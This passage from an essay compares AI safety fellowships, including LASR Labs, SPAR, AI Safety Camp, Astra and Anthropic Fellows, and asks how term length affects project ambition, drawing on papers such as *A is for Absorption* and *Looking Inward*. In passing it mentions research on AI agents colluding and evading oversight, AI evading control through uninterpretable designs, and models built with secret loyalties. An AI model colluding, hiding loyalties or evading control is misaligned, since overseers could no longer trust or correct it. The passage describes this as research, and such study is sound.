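Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. Chanin and colleagues suspected that absorption occurs because it lets an autoencoder use fewer latents. Since "dogs" always starts with D, one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Absorption matters for safety because a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate in some deceptive cases, with no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

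The project began with fairly little risk. A comparison of 200 autoencoders would have been worth reporting whether they did well or badly. It was also close to earlier work by the mentor, Joseph Bloom, who had co-written a 2023 study of how another model stores information about letters. The more ambitious result, which nobody could have promised in a proposal, came from investigating why the autoencoders did worse than expected. A low-risk question can therefore lead to a surprising result if the team has time to follow up on what it finds.

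The team worked quickly. The term began on 1 July 2024 and was due to end on 20 September, and the preprint is dated 22 September. DeepMind's paper on the autoencoders is dated August, so unless the team had early access, it ran most of the published experiments in about the last seven weeks. Early access is possible because Bloom is one of the people behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such autoencoders. Either way, the team saved a lot of time and computing because it didn't have to train any autoencoders.

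The experiments were also easy to divide. Besides making the main comparison and measuring absorption, the fellows checked how well the model could spell, tried to change which letter it gave by editing latents, and compared two ways of choosing the latent for each letter. They also built an interactive website for exploring the results. All four fellows are credited equally.

The first version of *A is for Absorption* covered one model, one type of autoencoder and one task, and didn't test the explanation for why absorption happens. In the discussion under their post about the paper, the team regretted not having had time to try a possible remedy, training a second autoencoder on the first, or to look further into how a latent can skip particular words. They hoped to test their explanation later in a small artificial model where they could control how often two features occur together. The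 team of four had made many measurements in eleven weeks, but most of the theoretical work remained.

In 2024, a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable AI accepted *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, which the conference's website lists with a narrower subtitle that mentions only spelling tasks. On 4 December 2025, 17 months after the term began, the paper was presented as a talk at the main conference, an opportunity that only a small share of accepted papers get. By then it had another author, Satvik Golechha, and its abstract had moved from spelling to hierarchical features in general, such as "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". The broader claim presumably rests partly on work done after the term.

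The additional year seems to have served the same purpose as an extension at MATS. The term was long enough for a team to discover an effect and measure it in one setting, but showing that the effect was general took much longer. Most LASR projects probably don't go this far, since this is one of the programme's most successful papers. At the end of 2024, though, it had one workshop acceptance, the same as each of the other four papers in its cohort.

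## SPAR and AI Safety Camp: three months part-time

SPAR and AI Safety Camp form teams around ready-made projects, as LASR Labs does, but their fellows work remotely and part-time, mostly without pay. Having so little time may limit fellows to small tasks that someone has planned in advance. But those who are unpaid and don't have to produce a paper may also feel free to try strange questions. The two programmes are about the same length but differ in who proposes the projects and how organisers choose them, so comparing them helps show how much the part-time hours matter.

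### SPAR: a piece of the mentor's research

Each SPAR project starts with a mentor's proposal. For the spring 2026 round, mentors submitted proposals by early December, fellows applied to particular projects by mid-January, and the research ran from 16 February to 16 May. Each project therefore had a plan about ten weeks before any fellow started. The mentor decides how many fellows to take, and can take none. SPAR looks for projects that a mentor can scope for three months of part-time work, so mentors have to fit their projects to that limit before applying.

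SPAR's rules also let a professor, a postdoc or an employee of an AI lab propose any project within its subjects, but require a junior graduate student or a former MATS fellow to stay close to their existing research. This restriction presumably prevents some failures, since the mentor will know the area, but it also excludes some odd ideas from junior mentors.

According to *Mentor*, a listing for SPAR's autumn 2025 round, fellows have to write regular reports, including one at the midpoint and one at the end, because SPAR wants each project to have "legible outputs". The round closes with Demo Day, an online conference where, SPAR says, the best posters and talks shared $7,000 in prizes last year. A part-time project can be fairly expensive, since SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other expenses, thirty times what AI Safety Camp budgets per project for its next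 edition.

SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. It said they typically required 5 to 20 hours a week, but later raised the upper limit on its website to 40. A fellow working 40 hours a week works as much as one at LASR Labs, so "part-time" may no longer describe everyone in the programme.

With such a wide range of hours, one could ask whether the projects that want more time also aim at more. SPAR's announcement gives the hours only for the round as a whole, which doesn't answer that. Team sizes allow a rougher comparison. At an earlier Demo Day, SPAR listed these four projects first in alphabetical order:

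| Project | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Alignment and economics | 3 |
| An attempt to fully sparsify a toy language model | 4 |
| A benchmark for collusion between AI agents in bargaining | 5 |
| Whether untrusted hardware can perform trusted computations | 2 |

The smallest team arguably had the hardest question, while the largest was building a benchmark, which is easy to divide because each person can write scenarios or test different models. Four titles are very weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that mentors take on more people when the work can be split up, whether or not the project is more ambitious.

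A large team can also leave less of the mentor's time for each fellow. If a mentor gives the minimum of two hours a week, five fellows get the equivalent of 24 minutes each. That may be enough for people adding test cases to a benchmark, but probably not for someone who doesn't yet know what to measure.

### AI Safety Camp: a team around a project lead

At AI Safety Camp, the person who proposes a project also works on it. For the 2026 edition, project leads had to apply by 28 September 2025 and had until 19 October to improve their proposals with the organisers' help. The organisers guaranteed each lead at least one call and judged only the improved version. Leads chose their teams by 21 December, and the teams worked from 12 January to 19 April. A lead had about 15 weeks between the first deadline and the opening weekend, slightly longer than the 14-week project.

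AI Safety Camp's 11th edition had 27 public projects. A lead has to propose a project, plan it and take part in it, which Linda Linsefors, a former organiser, thinks is much easier than giving general mentorship. This lets the camp accept leads few people in the field have heard of. One of them, Tristan Williams, thought he probably had too little experience to lead a project at SPAR.

The camp used to leave more of the planning to its fellows. The third edition took place in a Spanish hotel, and the fourth moved online when the pandemic began. In a later virtual edition, according to AI Safety Camp, fellows discussed and chose a proposal together, then worked on it in intensive sprints. In a subsequent edition, mentors supplied the projects. The essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* guesses that this was because some groups had picked poor projects and run into trouble, but is unsure whether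 better topics would make up for any loss of engagement. The organisers later "converged on a research lead format", which the camp still uses. Over the years, they moved most of the choice of question to before the term.

They also judge proposals partly on whether a remote team could do the project in three months, and the organisers suggest, but don't require, cutting a very ambitious project down to a sub-goal. Together, these are direct evidence that a short term reduces scope. But a sub-goal can be part of a much larger effort. One 2026 lead, Matt Farr, had already written a position paper arguing that future AI could evade control by proposing new designs that researchers can't interpret. His team's main task was to develop one section of it.

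### What teams planned to do with ten hours a week

Everyone at the camp works about the same hours, so its projects show how much plans can vary within the same time commitment. The table below covers nine of the 27 projects, taking every third one in the order AI Safety Camp announced them. The last column is a rough judgement based on each lead's summary.

| Subject | Planned result | If the main idea failed |
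|---|---|---|
| Groups campaigning against harms from AI | Contact with hundreds of people and organisations, and a united front | A list of contacts |
| Psychological risks of chatbots | A report and two or three prototype safeguards | Still a report |
| Markets in permits for computing power | A simulation, a short paper and a checklist for regulators | Still a paper |
| Collusion between AI agents in market games | Findings on when agents collude and whether oversight detects it | Still a paper |
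| Rare, possibly catastrophic behaviour in AI agents | An efficient algorithm for bringing it out | Possibly nothing |
| Why AI is so uneven across tasks | An argument that AI will struggle to act as a coherent whole | Possibly nothing |
| Misaligned agents in systems with weak security | Threat models, experiments and defences | Probably some experiments |
| Reasoning circuits in language models | A library of circuits that recur across many prompts | Probably the software |
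| Agents that increase human power | A design for such agents and software to implement it | Software with little use |

The plans differ widely in scope. The team studying chatbots wanted to review existing evidence and design a few safeguards, while the security team had three lines of work and hoped to lay out a new subfield in 14 part-time weeks. The plans also differ in how likely they were to yield a result. Three of the nine would have given their teams something to publish almost whatever they found, but at least two could easily have produced nothing.

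Leads wrote these summaries to attract team members, so they had a reason to make their projects sound important. Some of the larger plans probably shrank once the work began. Still, some leads proposed ambitious projects despite a limit of ten hours a week.

### From a camp project to an organisation

Part of the organisers' case for the camp is that a project can continue long after the term ends. Ellen, one of the organisers, calls the camp part incubator in the fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and counts ten organisations that its alumni went on to found.

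That number makes the camp's role look larger than the evidence shows. It seems to include any organisation with a former fellow among its founders, such as Apollo Research, which two alumni helped start. They might have done so without the camp. Ellen names three organisations that came out of conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. Of these, AI Standards Lab has the clearest link to a camp project.

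AI Standards Lab drafts material for technical AI safety standards. These matter particularly in the EU, where the AI Act sets out broad duties and standards committees work out how companies can meet them. Ariel Gil, who took part in the eighth camp in 2023 and now works at the lab, says it began as a camp project. He guesses that without it he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that the EU standards would be "a lot weaker". The lab was still active two years after that camp, in June 2025, when its standards expert, Koen Holtman, helped update *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide to the EU process.

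Gil thinks the format works because volunteers can try an idea that is too unproven for funders, then raise money more easily if they get early results. He accepts that some projects will fail. On this view, the work done during the term can be modest even if the larger effort is ambitious, because the purpose of the term is to find out whether the idea deserves more time. Gil is well placed to know how the lab began, but he was writing in support of a fundraiser he had also donated to, and his estimate of the effect on EU standards is hard to check.

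The grants that camp projects later received give a better idea of how often this happens. Ellen lists 11 projects that raised about $1.4 million between them:

| Project | Camp edition | Later grants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI | 8th | $594,000 | 43% |
| Whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe | 7th | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modelling cooperation | 3rd | $240,000 | 17% |
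| Modularity | 6th | $125,000 | 9% |
| Seven others | 1st, 4th, 5th, 6th and 9th | $114,000 | 8% |

The project at the top of the list is probably the one that became AI Standards Lab, given its subject and edition. The second seems to be Ellen's own, since he says elsewhere on the page that his project on the limits of controlling AI received $305,000. Four projects received 92% of the money. Only two of the ninth camp's 26 projects appear on the list, with $10,000 each, although that camp's teams had had less than a year to find funders.

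Some projects lasted beyond the camp without becoming organisations. Lucius Bushnaq, a fellow in the sixth edition, says his project continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research. A camp project on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, also preceded the Dovetail fellowship. In other cases, the term itself made a project more ambitious. Chris Leong led a team on wise AI advisers and initially planned to train them by imitation. During the camp, he decided to study them more generally and try to build a subfield around them.

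Unlike MATS, which funds extensions, the camp does not pay for work after the official term, and the organisers advise new team members not to commit to anything beyond it. A project therefore needs at least one person who can keep working on it unpaid until a grant arrives, and some good projects probably end because nobody on the team can. Most camp projects seem to stay small, and a few grow much larger.

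### Does part-time work require small, planned tasks?

Part-time hours and advance planning don't always go together. LASR Labs is full-time and gives its teams ready-made projects, while some earlier camps let their teams decide what to do. One 2026 lead, with a project on using consumer pressure on AI companies, still left the plan for the team to negotiate. Advance planning seems to have more to do with recruitment, since a programme that asks people to apply for a particular project has to describe it first.

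Part-time hours make it much harder to start without a plan. Each Team Shard fellow at MATS spent more hours on five weeks of exploration than an AI Safety Camp member has for the whole term. The camp member's hours may not even be enough to learn the field and write up the project. Someone therefore has to do much of the thinking in advance, and at both SPAR and AI Safety Camp that is mainly the person proposing the project.

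It is less clear whether the resulting projects are small. SPAR says most of its projects lead to papers or preprints. By early 2025, Ellen could name seven papers from AI Safety Camp, which had run nine editions and started a tenth. His list may be incomplete, and SPAR doesn't give a count, so the real gap could be smaller. But both programmes are remote, part-time and about three months long, so their length and part-time format can't explain much of the gap. SPAR's experienced mentors, compulsory reports and larger computing budgets seem more likely explanations, along with the extra hours some of its fellows work.

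Many SPAR papers probably depend on work done after the term. SPAR has said that mentors can use a new round to add people to an ongoing project, so one project can span several rounds. AI Safety Camp also hosts some research agendas repeatedly. A fellow who joins for one term may work on a small part of a large project, and only that part has to fit into 13 or 14 weeks.

Part-time work also suits some projects better than full-time work. Marcel Mir, a lawyer in the ninth camp, joined a team that set out to design a simple technical way for companies to meet an EU requirement on disclosing their training data. The project grew into a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office that summer, and some of the team stayed in touch with the people drafting the rules. A full-time fellow would have had less use for the weeks before the consultation, and a ten-week term might have ended before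 it began. Part-time work also suited the team that wanted to contact hundreds of campaigners and then had to wait for replies.

Fellows with jobs or courses can easily neglect a project, though. Leong says the weekly meetings several times made him finish work he would otherwise have put off. Neglect probably does more harm to work on a question that someone has to keep in mind for days at a time than to a list of separate tasks, but neither programme seems to have measured the effect.

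### Unpaid work and unusual questions

AI Safety Camp's list includes many unusual projects. One team wanted to create a common format for people and AI systems to exchange their values, partly in emoji. Another planned to design computer interfaces "somewhere between functional and speculative". The team working on human power, in the last row of the table of camp projects, held that maximising any measure of what people want is inherently unsafe. It proposed agents that would gently increase people's long-term power to pursue whatever goals they have.

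SPAR's fellows are usually unpaid too, and they don't seem to be required to write a paper either. But in spring 2026, 58 of its projects were on alignment, evaluations and control, 45 on policy and 18 on interpretability, all well-established subjects. The two most speculative categories, the philosophy of AI and AI welfare, had seven and six projects, at most a tenth of the round. These counts probably understate SPAR's variety, since a project on interpretability or control can also be unusual. Still, lack of pay alone doesn't seem to produce unusual questions.

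The way AI Safety Camp accepts projects is probably a better explanation. Linsefors says that projects have only had to meet a minimum standard and haven't competed with each other. In the ninth edition, she and Ellen disagreed about whether advanced AI can be made safe at all, but each could accept projects without the other's agreement, so a strange idea had to convince only one of them. Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a consistent account of how it might help and no large risk of harm.

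The camp can afford to be this open because the work is unpaid. For the 11th edition, Ellen estimated that it could host 25 projects with $40,000 in new donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. That is roughly $2,400 per project, a small fraction of what one MATS fellow now gets for computing alone. A programme that spends so little on each project can accept many that will probably fail, while organisers who pay for stipends, housing and offices have to be more selective.

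Without pay, the camp probably also loses some people who can't afford to work for free, and it may lose their ideas too. When the camp had money, it offered $1,000 to each team member who said the money would help, or about $7 an hour for 140 hours. Ellen wrote that these stipends help people commit and let young researchers avoid side jobs.

### The dispute over quality

In January 2024, the organisers were running the camp's ninth edition without funding. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt [Ellen] and Linsefors, 2024) appealed for donations, which started a long argument about whether the camp deserved the money.

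Thomas Kwa, a critic in the comments, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason. MATS had become more prestigious, so he expected the camp to attract weaker applicants. He also looked at the papers the camp credited to its projects and found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. He thought this was poor, given that the previous edition alone had 52 fellows.

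Linsefors agreed that the camp's fellows were less talented on average than those at MATS, but said this was by design. A programme with a lower bar will find some good people whom MATS misses, and some camp alumni have later got into MATS. She also argued that most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, which a list of papers from camp projects leaves out. Bushnaq added that the whole list had only about eight papers, so the rate hadn't obviously fallen. He had been impressed with the early editions' results, and wasn't surprised that publication counts didn't reflect them.

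Linsefors and Kwa were partly arguing about different things. Linsefors's reply is a good defence of the camp as a way into the field, but it does little to show that the projects are valuable. Kwa's count is more relevant to the projects, though it leaves out campaigns, policy work and new organisations.

Kwa also objected that the camp itself had commissioned Arb Research to assess its impact. Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. Linsefors replied that the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it reported. However, Arb is also one of the three organisations that Ellen says came out of the camp. The estimate may still be right, but it should be given little weight until someone with fewer ties to the camp checks it.

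Oliver Habryka's criticism was more directly about the format. He assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions, and looked at the leads and teams for what he thought was the 2023 edition. He was excited about only a small fraction of them and thought the leads were much worse than in previous years. He gave this a lot of weight because the camp was relying more on its leads, and he recommended against funding it. Linsefors later replied that this was one person's opinion, and that the camp's openness explained both the projects Habryka liked and the many he didn't. Bushnaq looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they seemed no worse on average than those in his own edition, even though established mentors had proposed the projects in his.

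If Habryka remembered the year correctly, he advised against the eighth edition, which produced AI Standards Lab. The policy project from that camp raised more than any other on Ellen's list, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. He may still have been right about the rest, and the policy project may have been among the few he liked. But an edition that looks weak on average can still contain a project that becomes important.

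For its 12th edition, AI Safety Camp plans to examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously when leads apply. That should raise average quality, but it may also exclude some of the strange projects that a more selective programme would reject.

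## Astra: a five-month fellowship built around placement

Constellation's Astra Fellowship is at the opposite extreme from AI Safety Camp. It has a large computing budget and the longest term of the six programmes, at 21 weeks. Astra should be a good test of whether longer terms lead to more ambitious projects, but the first fellows with a 21-week term started in September 2026, so everything that Astra fellows have published so far began under a shorter format.

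### From three months to five

| Cohort | Term | Weeks | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 8 January to 1 April | 12 | None advertised |
| Spring 2026 | 5 January to 31 March | 12 | Three months, to the end of June |
| Autumn 2026 | 14 September to 5 February 2027 | 21 | None advertised |

The first cohort had places for about 20 people, with flexible start and end dates, according to *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*. It overlapped with a winter MATS term of similar length, and four mentors (Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans) took part in both. When a reader asked how to choose between the programmes, one reply gave the mentors and the location as the main differences. Another pointed out that MATS had a four-month extension, whereas Astra advertised none. This overlap is about as close to a controlled comparison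 as these fellowships have come, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

Constellation advertised the spring 2026 cohort as lasting "3-6 months", which meant a 12-week term and an extension of about 13 weeks. The autumn format replaces both with a single term. Everyone now gets nine more weeks than the old term, but four fewer than a fellow who stayed until the end of June. If a share *p* of the spring fellows took the whole extension, their average stay was:

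average weeks = 12 + 13p

This equals 21 when *p* is about 69%. If more than 69% of the spring fellows stayed on, the new format is shorter on average than the old one. Constellation doesn't seem to have published the actual share.

The organisers also don't seem to have explained why they chose five months. With a single term, they select fellows only once, and fellows can plan for the full 21 weeks from the first day. In spring, a fellow who wanted to do a four-month project had to start it without knowing whether they would get the extension.

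### The two streams

The empirical stream covers machine learning research on topics such as AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developers) and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people can't easily check). Constellation lists 11 mentors for the stream, five of them from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in AI control. Fellows meet a mentor and a research manager every week.

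The strategy and governance stream is for people who want to work out which risks matter most and what governments, companies or the field should do about them. It has 34 mentors, of whom 13 work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and most of the others at think tanks and small nonprofits. Constellation wants these fellows to be able to work on "difficult and unscoped problems". Professionals with several years in AI safety can work without a mentor, with support from Constellation's staff. At SPAR, by contrast, a mentor has to fit the project to three months before anyone applies. Astra's approach probably also produces more projects that are too large, since nobody has checked in advance that five months is enough.

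Fellows in both streams get $8,400 a month, or about $42,000 over the term. Only empirical fellows also get the advertised computing budget of about $15,000 a month, which brings the maximum combined support to about $117,000 per fellow.

According to Constellation, the team that manages research at Astra also supports Anthropic's fellows and a similar fellowship at OpenAI. So if Astra's projects differ from Anthropic's, the quality of research management is probably not the reason.

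### Research time or time to find a job

Most of what Constellation publishes about Astra is about careers. Constellation lists four strategies for reducing the risks from AI: first, finding talented people and placing them in influential jobs, then helping founders start organisations, helping existing organisations grow, and bringing people in the field together. In the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the latest round, bruce wrote that Astra is "especially proud of being a pipeline for full time work in AI safety". Constellation also expects many fellows to join the organisations that host them, which makes the mentors prospective employers.

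The programme's headline result is also about jobs. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, while bruce says that 80% "landed" such jobs after Astra. Constellation's figure could include people who found their job two years later, and bruce's could include people who have since left the field. Either figure amounts to about 16 people in a cohort of 20. Astra selects applicants who are likely to do well, so some of those 16 would have found similar jobs without it.

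The first cohort had a 12-week term, so its record can't show that five months works better than three. Its placement rate also had little room to improve, since only about four people were not working full-time in the field. A longer term might still lead to better jobs, and Constellation says it now wants to place more people in the highest-impact roles and help fellows launch new projects.

Job applications alone wouldn't fill the extra time. Suppose applications take a day a week throughout the term, as one MATS fellow estimated. Under the first section's assumptions, they would reduce research time from 7 weeks to 4.6 in a 12-week term, and from 16 weeks to 11.8 in a 21-week term. A fellow applying for jobs throughout the longer term would still have about two and a half times as much research time as one doing the same in the shorter term.

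But the research can itself be a long job trial. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, during the first cohort and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris at Redwood Research and now runs a team there. Another nine weeks would give a host more evidence about whether to hire someone. It would also give the fellow more reason to pick a project that the host cares about and that will probably work. This would make projects less risky at a cautious organisation, though a host that likes strange ideas could make them riskier.

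So the extra months probably help fellows' careers largely by giving them more time to do research. There is strong evidence that Astra as a whole is built around placement, but no direct evidence that Constellation chose five months for that reason. The computing budget is larger than the stipend, which suggests that Constellation takes the research seriously.

### The argument for strategists

Constellation's most explicit argument for spending five months at Astra concerns the strategy and governance stream. The organisations in its building report that even people who have completed established AI safety programmes often lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. Constellation thinks fellows can learn these by working closely with one strategy organisation while getting feedback from senior people at many others. Fellows also do exercises that test their plans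 against the incentives of politicians and AI companies. Constellation therefore expects five months there to do more for a fellow's career than the same work done elsewhere.

Constellation's best example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started the scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, their mentor in the first cohort. It came out in April 2025, a year after the term ended. Lifland and Dean also co-founded the AI Futures Project, and both are now Astra mentors. Constellation's other evidence is testimonials, including one from Bhatt, who says no other place has as high a density of AI safety talent.

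These examples make the argument plausible, but Constellation chose them, and none includes a comparison with similar work done elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean might have written their scenario without sharing an office. The argument is also mainly about the place. *AI 2027* began in a 12-week term, which suggests that three months at Constellation can be enough to start something ambitious.

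A better argument for a longer fellowship is that people working on an unscoped problem may need a month or two to find out what others have tried and who would act on their conclusions. Two months would take up most of a 12-week term but less than half of a 21-week one. Constellation doesn't seem to make this argument.

Constellation could partly test its claim about the place by comparing fellows in Berkeley with similar fellows elsewhere. It now lets UK-based empirical fellows work from the London office that LASR Labs uses, and allows a few to work remotely. If the Berkeley fellows did much better, that would be some evidence for the claim, although it would come only from the empirical stream.

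### A project on introspection

The clearest example of research from the first cohort is *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. It credits Felix Binder's work to an Astra fellowship, almost certainly in the first cohort.

A model that correctly gives its own name may just be repeating its training data. The team therefore asked the model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, since it was unlikely to have read those answers anywhere. For instance, they gave it the start of a number sequence and asked whether the next number it produced would be odd or even. The model had to reply without first writing out the number or any reasoning.

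They first trained a model, M1, to answer such questions about itself, using 30,000 examples. Then they trained a different model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour, and compared the two on new types of prompts:

self-prediction advantage = M1's accuracy about M1 − M2's accuracy about M1

If M1 had only learned patterns from the examples, a more capable M2 should have done at least as well. But when M1 was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and M2 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama did better by 17 percentage points. In another experiment, the team trained a model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions about itself changed to match.

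The project was risky by the test in the first section. A negative result would have been hard to publish, because it might only have meant that the training or the questions were poor. Success could have been very useful, because people could ask an introspective model about hidden goals, or perhaps about whether it is suffering. The team found a more limited ability. The models couldn't predict properties of longer answers, such as film reviews, and the training didn't help them with related tasks like coordinating with a copy of themselves. Binder and colleagues accept that the ability has no practical use yet, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it.

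The paper appeared on 17 October 2024, 40 weeks after the cohort began and 28 weeks after it ended. Much of the published work must date from after the term, because the team used a version of GPT-4o from 13 May, six weeks after the end, and Llama 3.1, which Meta didn't release until July. A 21-week term with the same starting date would have ended on 3 June, which is also too early to compare the two models.

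Binder may have had few results by 1 April. The team's version of GPT-3.5 was available for most of the term, but they never found clear evidence of introspection in it. They also tested GPT-4, which they could train only because OpenAI gave them access, and they don't say when they got it. If the programme had required a finished paper by week 12, they might have chosen an easier question. Astra advertised no extension that year, but the work continued anyway, as did the MATS refusal project from the same winter.

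The paper also took much more than one fellow's time. Evans had the original idea and supervised the project. Binder wrote the proposal and built the first version of most experiments, while James Chua, who had separate funding, later ran most of them and trained the final models. Robert Long, who was also working with Astra's first cohort, helped define introspection. Another author, Henry Sleight, provided advice and research management. Constellation says Sleight was himself an Astra fellow who worked on introspection, model collapse and jailbreaks. Fellows could evidently share a project or divide their time among several, so the figure of 840 person-hours for a 21-week fellow is a poor guide to the size of an Astra project.

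### What the spring 2026 cohort has produced

Two public outputs can be linked to the spring 2026 cohort with some confidence, and they are very different from each other.

One project that Constellation lists among past fellows' work is an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The European Open Source AI Index dates the model to January 2026. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a less reliable source, dates the evaluation to 3 April, so it can have taken at most 13 weeks. The researchers compared Kimi with three other leading models on several kinds of dangerous request and found that it refused less often than the Western ones. The project was large in scope but not very risky, because the results would have been worth publishing whichever model did best. Astra fellows did only part of the work, alongside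 researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and elsewhere.

The other output is about secret loyalties. An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without its users knowing. Joe Kwon, a fellow in the cohort, posted about them on 26 February, about seven weeks into the term. On 13 May he and nine co-authors published *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which proposes five lines of research, such as building models with artificial loyalties and testing whether auditors can detect them. They don't mention Astra, but they thank two of its mentors and a Constellation research manager, and Kwon has said that feedback at Astra helped him write the agenda. The ICML 2026 website lists a paper with the same five-part structure, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

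The agenda came out 18 weeks after the cohort began, too late for a 12-week term but within a 21-week one, so it is the best example so far of a project that suits the new length. Its ambition is harder to judge. The problem would matter a great deal if it became real, but a research agenda carries little risk of ending with nothing to publish, because other people, including some MATS fellows, will do most of the experiments. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, Kwon now works at Guidelight AI Standards and is one of two mentors for projects based on the agenda. His project therefore led to a supervising role as well as a paper.

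Constellation doesn't seem to have published a list of the cohort's projects or said how many fellows took the extension. Two outputs are too few to show what a typical Astra project looks like, let alone whether the longer format makes projects more ambitious. The autumn fellows are still in their first month.

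## Anthropic Fellows: one programme at three lengths

Anthropic has changed the length of its fellowship twice since the first fellows started in 2025. It has kept most of the same safety topics, including interpretability, AI control and the welfare of AI systems, so of the six programmes this one comes closest to testing the effect of length alone. The test is imperfect because Anthropic also changed the number of fellows, their pay and what it asks them to produce.

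### Six months, then two, then four

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, to start in mid-March 2025. The next round, which closed to applicants in August 2025, offered about two months from October. Fellows could then get another four months, depending on "how well the collaboration is going", according to the job advert. Anthropic offered the May and July 2026 cohorts four months, with a possible extension. The next cohort, in January 2027, will also have four months, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised the programme to its students.

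| Cohort | Term | Further time | Hours per fellow in the term | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (pilot) | 6 months | None advertised | About 1,040 | A first-author or joint first-author paper from every fellow |
| October 2025 | About 2 months | 4 months, by selection | About 350 | A public output, such as a paper submission |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months | Possible | About 680 | A public output, such as a paper submission |

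The October 2025 round was more like the pilot than it appears in the table. It lasted two months with a possible four-month extension, and Anthropic preferred applicants who could stay for all six. In effect, it had added a checkpoint to the pilot's format. Fellows chose projects in mid to late October and heard in mid-December whether they could continue until April.

The checkpoint probably discouraged risky projects. If onboarding and writing up take as long as the first section assumes, a two-month term leaves less than 4 weeks for research, compared with 12 in a four-month term and 21 in a six-month one. A fellow whose idea failed in November would have had little to show in December. MATS also selects fellows for its extension, but after 10 or 12 weeks. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many of the October fellows continued.

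Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the changes in length either. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the programme was successful enough for Anthropic to run several four-month cohorts a year. Shorter terms make that easier, but Anthropic may also have found that most projects didn't need six months, or that eight weeks was too early to decide on extensions.

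The weekly stipend also rose, from $2,100 in the October 2025 round to $3,850 in the 2026 rounds, which may have attracted more experienced applicants. If the 2026 fellows do better work than the October 2025 fellows, the longer term will be only one possible reason.

### Aims and the choice of project

In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to have a paper as first or joint first author by the end of the six months. The later aim of a public output is easier to meet, since software or a dataset can count and author order doesn't matter. It also suits teams better, because under the pilot's aim four fellows on one project would have had to share first authorship or write extra papers.

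A fellow who doesn't have to write a paper can in principle take more risks, but the pressure to publish has probably not fallen much. When Anthropic calls for applicants, it gives the share of fellows who publish, and many fellows want a job there.

According to Anthropic's latest call, fellows choose among ideas that mentors pitch, then shape the project with their mentor. In the October 2025 round, fellows chose over several discussion sessions in the first week. A project's size therefore depends on the mentor's judgement of what a newcomer can finish, as well as on the fellow's ambition.

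The mentors had some relevant experience, because Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before the pilot. One example in the pilot's announcement was the introspection paper by Binder and colleagues, which came out 40 weeks after its Astra cohort began, so Anthropic didn't only have quick projects in mind.

Emmanuel Ameisen, who mentored two of the pilot's fellows, seems to value speed, though. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he said that "having the research idea is not the hardest part" and that the most productive people find the shortest way to check an idea. He also considered interpretability fairly easy to enter, because newcomers can study open models without much computing power and need to learn only a few concepts. He was talking about research in general, and he acknowledged that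 some ideas are brilliant and hard to find. But a mentor with this view will probably pitch questions that fellows can start answering within weeks.

Anthropic selects fellows for speed as well. In 2025, applicants discussed research ideas for 15 minutes and did a five-hour research task, and in its 2026 call Anthropic asked for people who "can implement ideas quickly". Fellows also work mainly with open models and with commercial ones they reach through public interfaces. This rules out projects that need access to the internals of Claude, Anthropic's own model, however long the term is.

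### How soon the pilot's results appeared

The best-known results came out much earlier than September 2025, although most results would have come out then or later if projects had lasted the full six months. The table counts weeks from 15 March 2025, and the months for subliminal learning and Petri come from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

| Output | Released | Weeks after the pilot began |
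|---|---|---|
| Open-source circuit tracing | 29 May 2025 | 11 |
| Agentic misalignment | By 23 June 2025 | 14 at most |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | 15–20 |
| Petri, a tool for auditing models | October 2025 | 29–33 |
| Stress tests of model specifications | 24 October 2025 | 32 |

The circuit tracing and agentic misalignment projects would have fitted into a four-month term, and the subliminal learning project might have. None of the three would have fitted into two months. But these figures measure how long a project took only if it started when the pilot did and nobody had already done part of the work.

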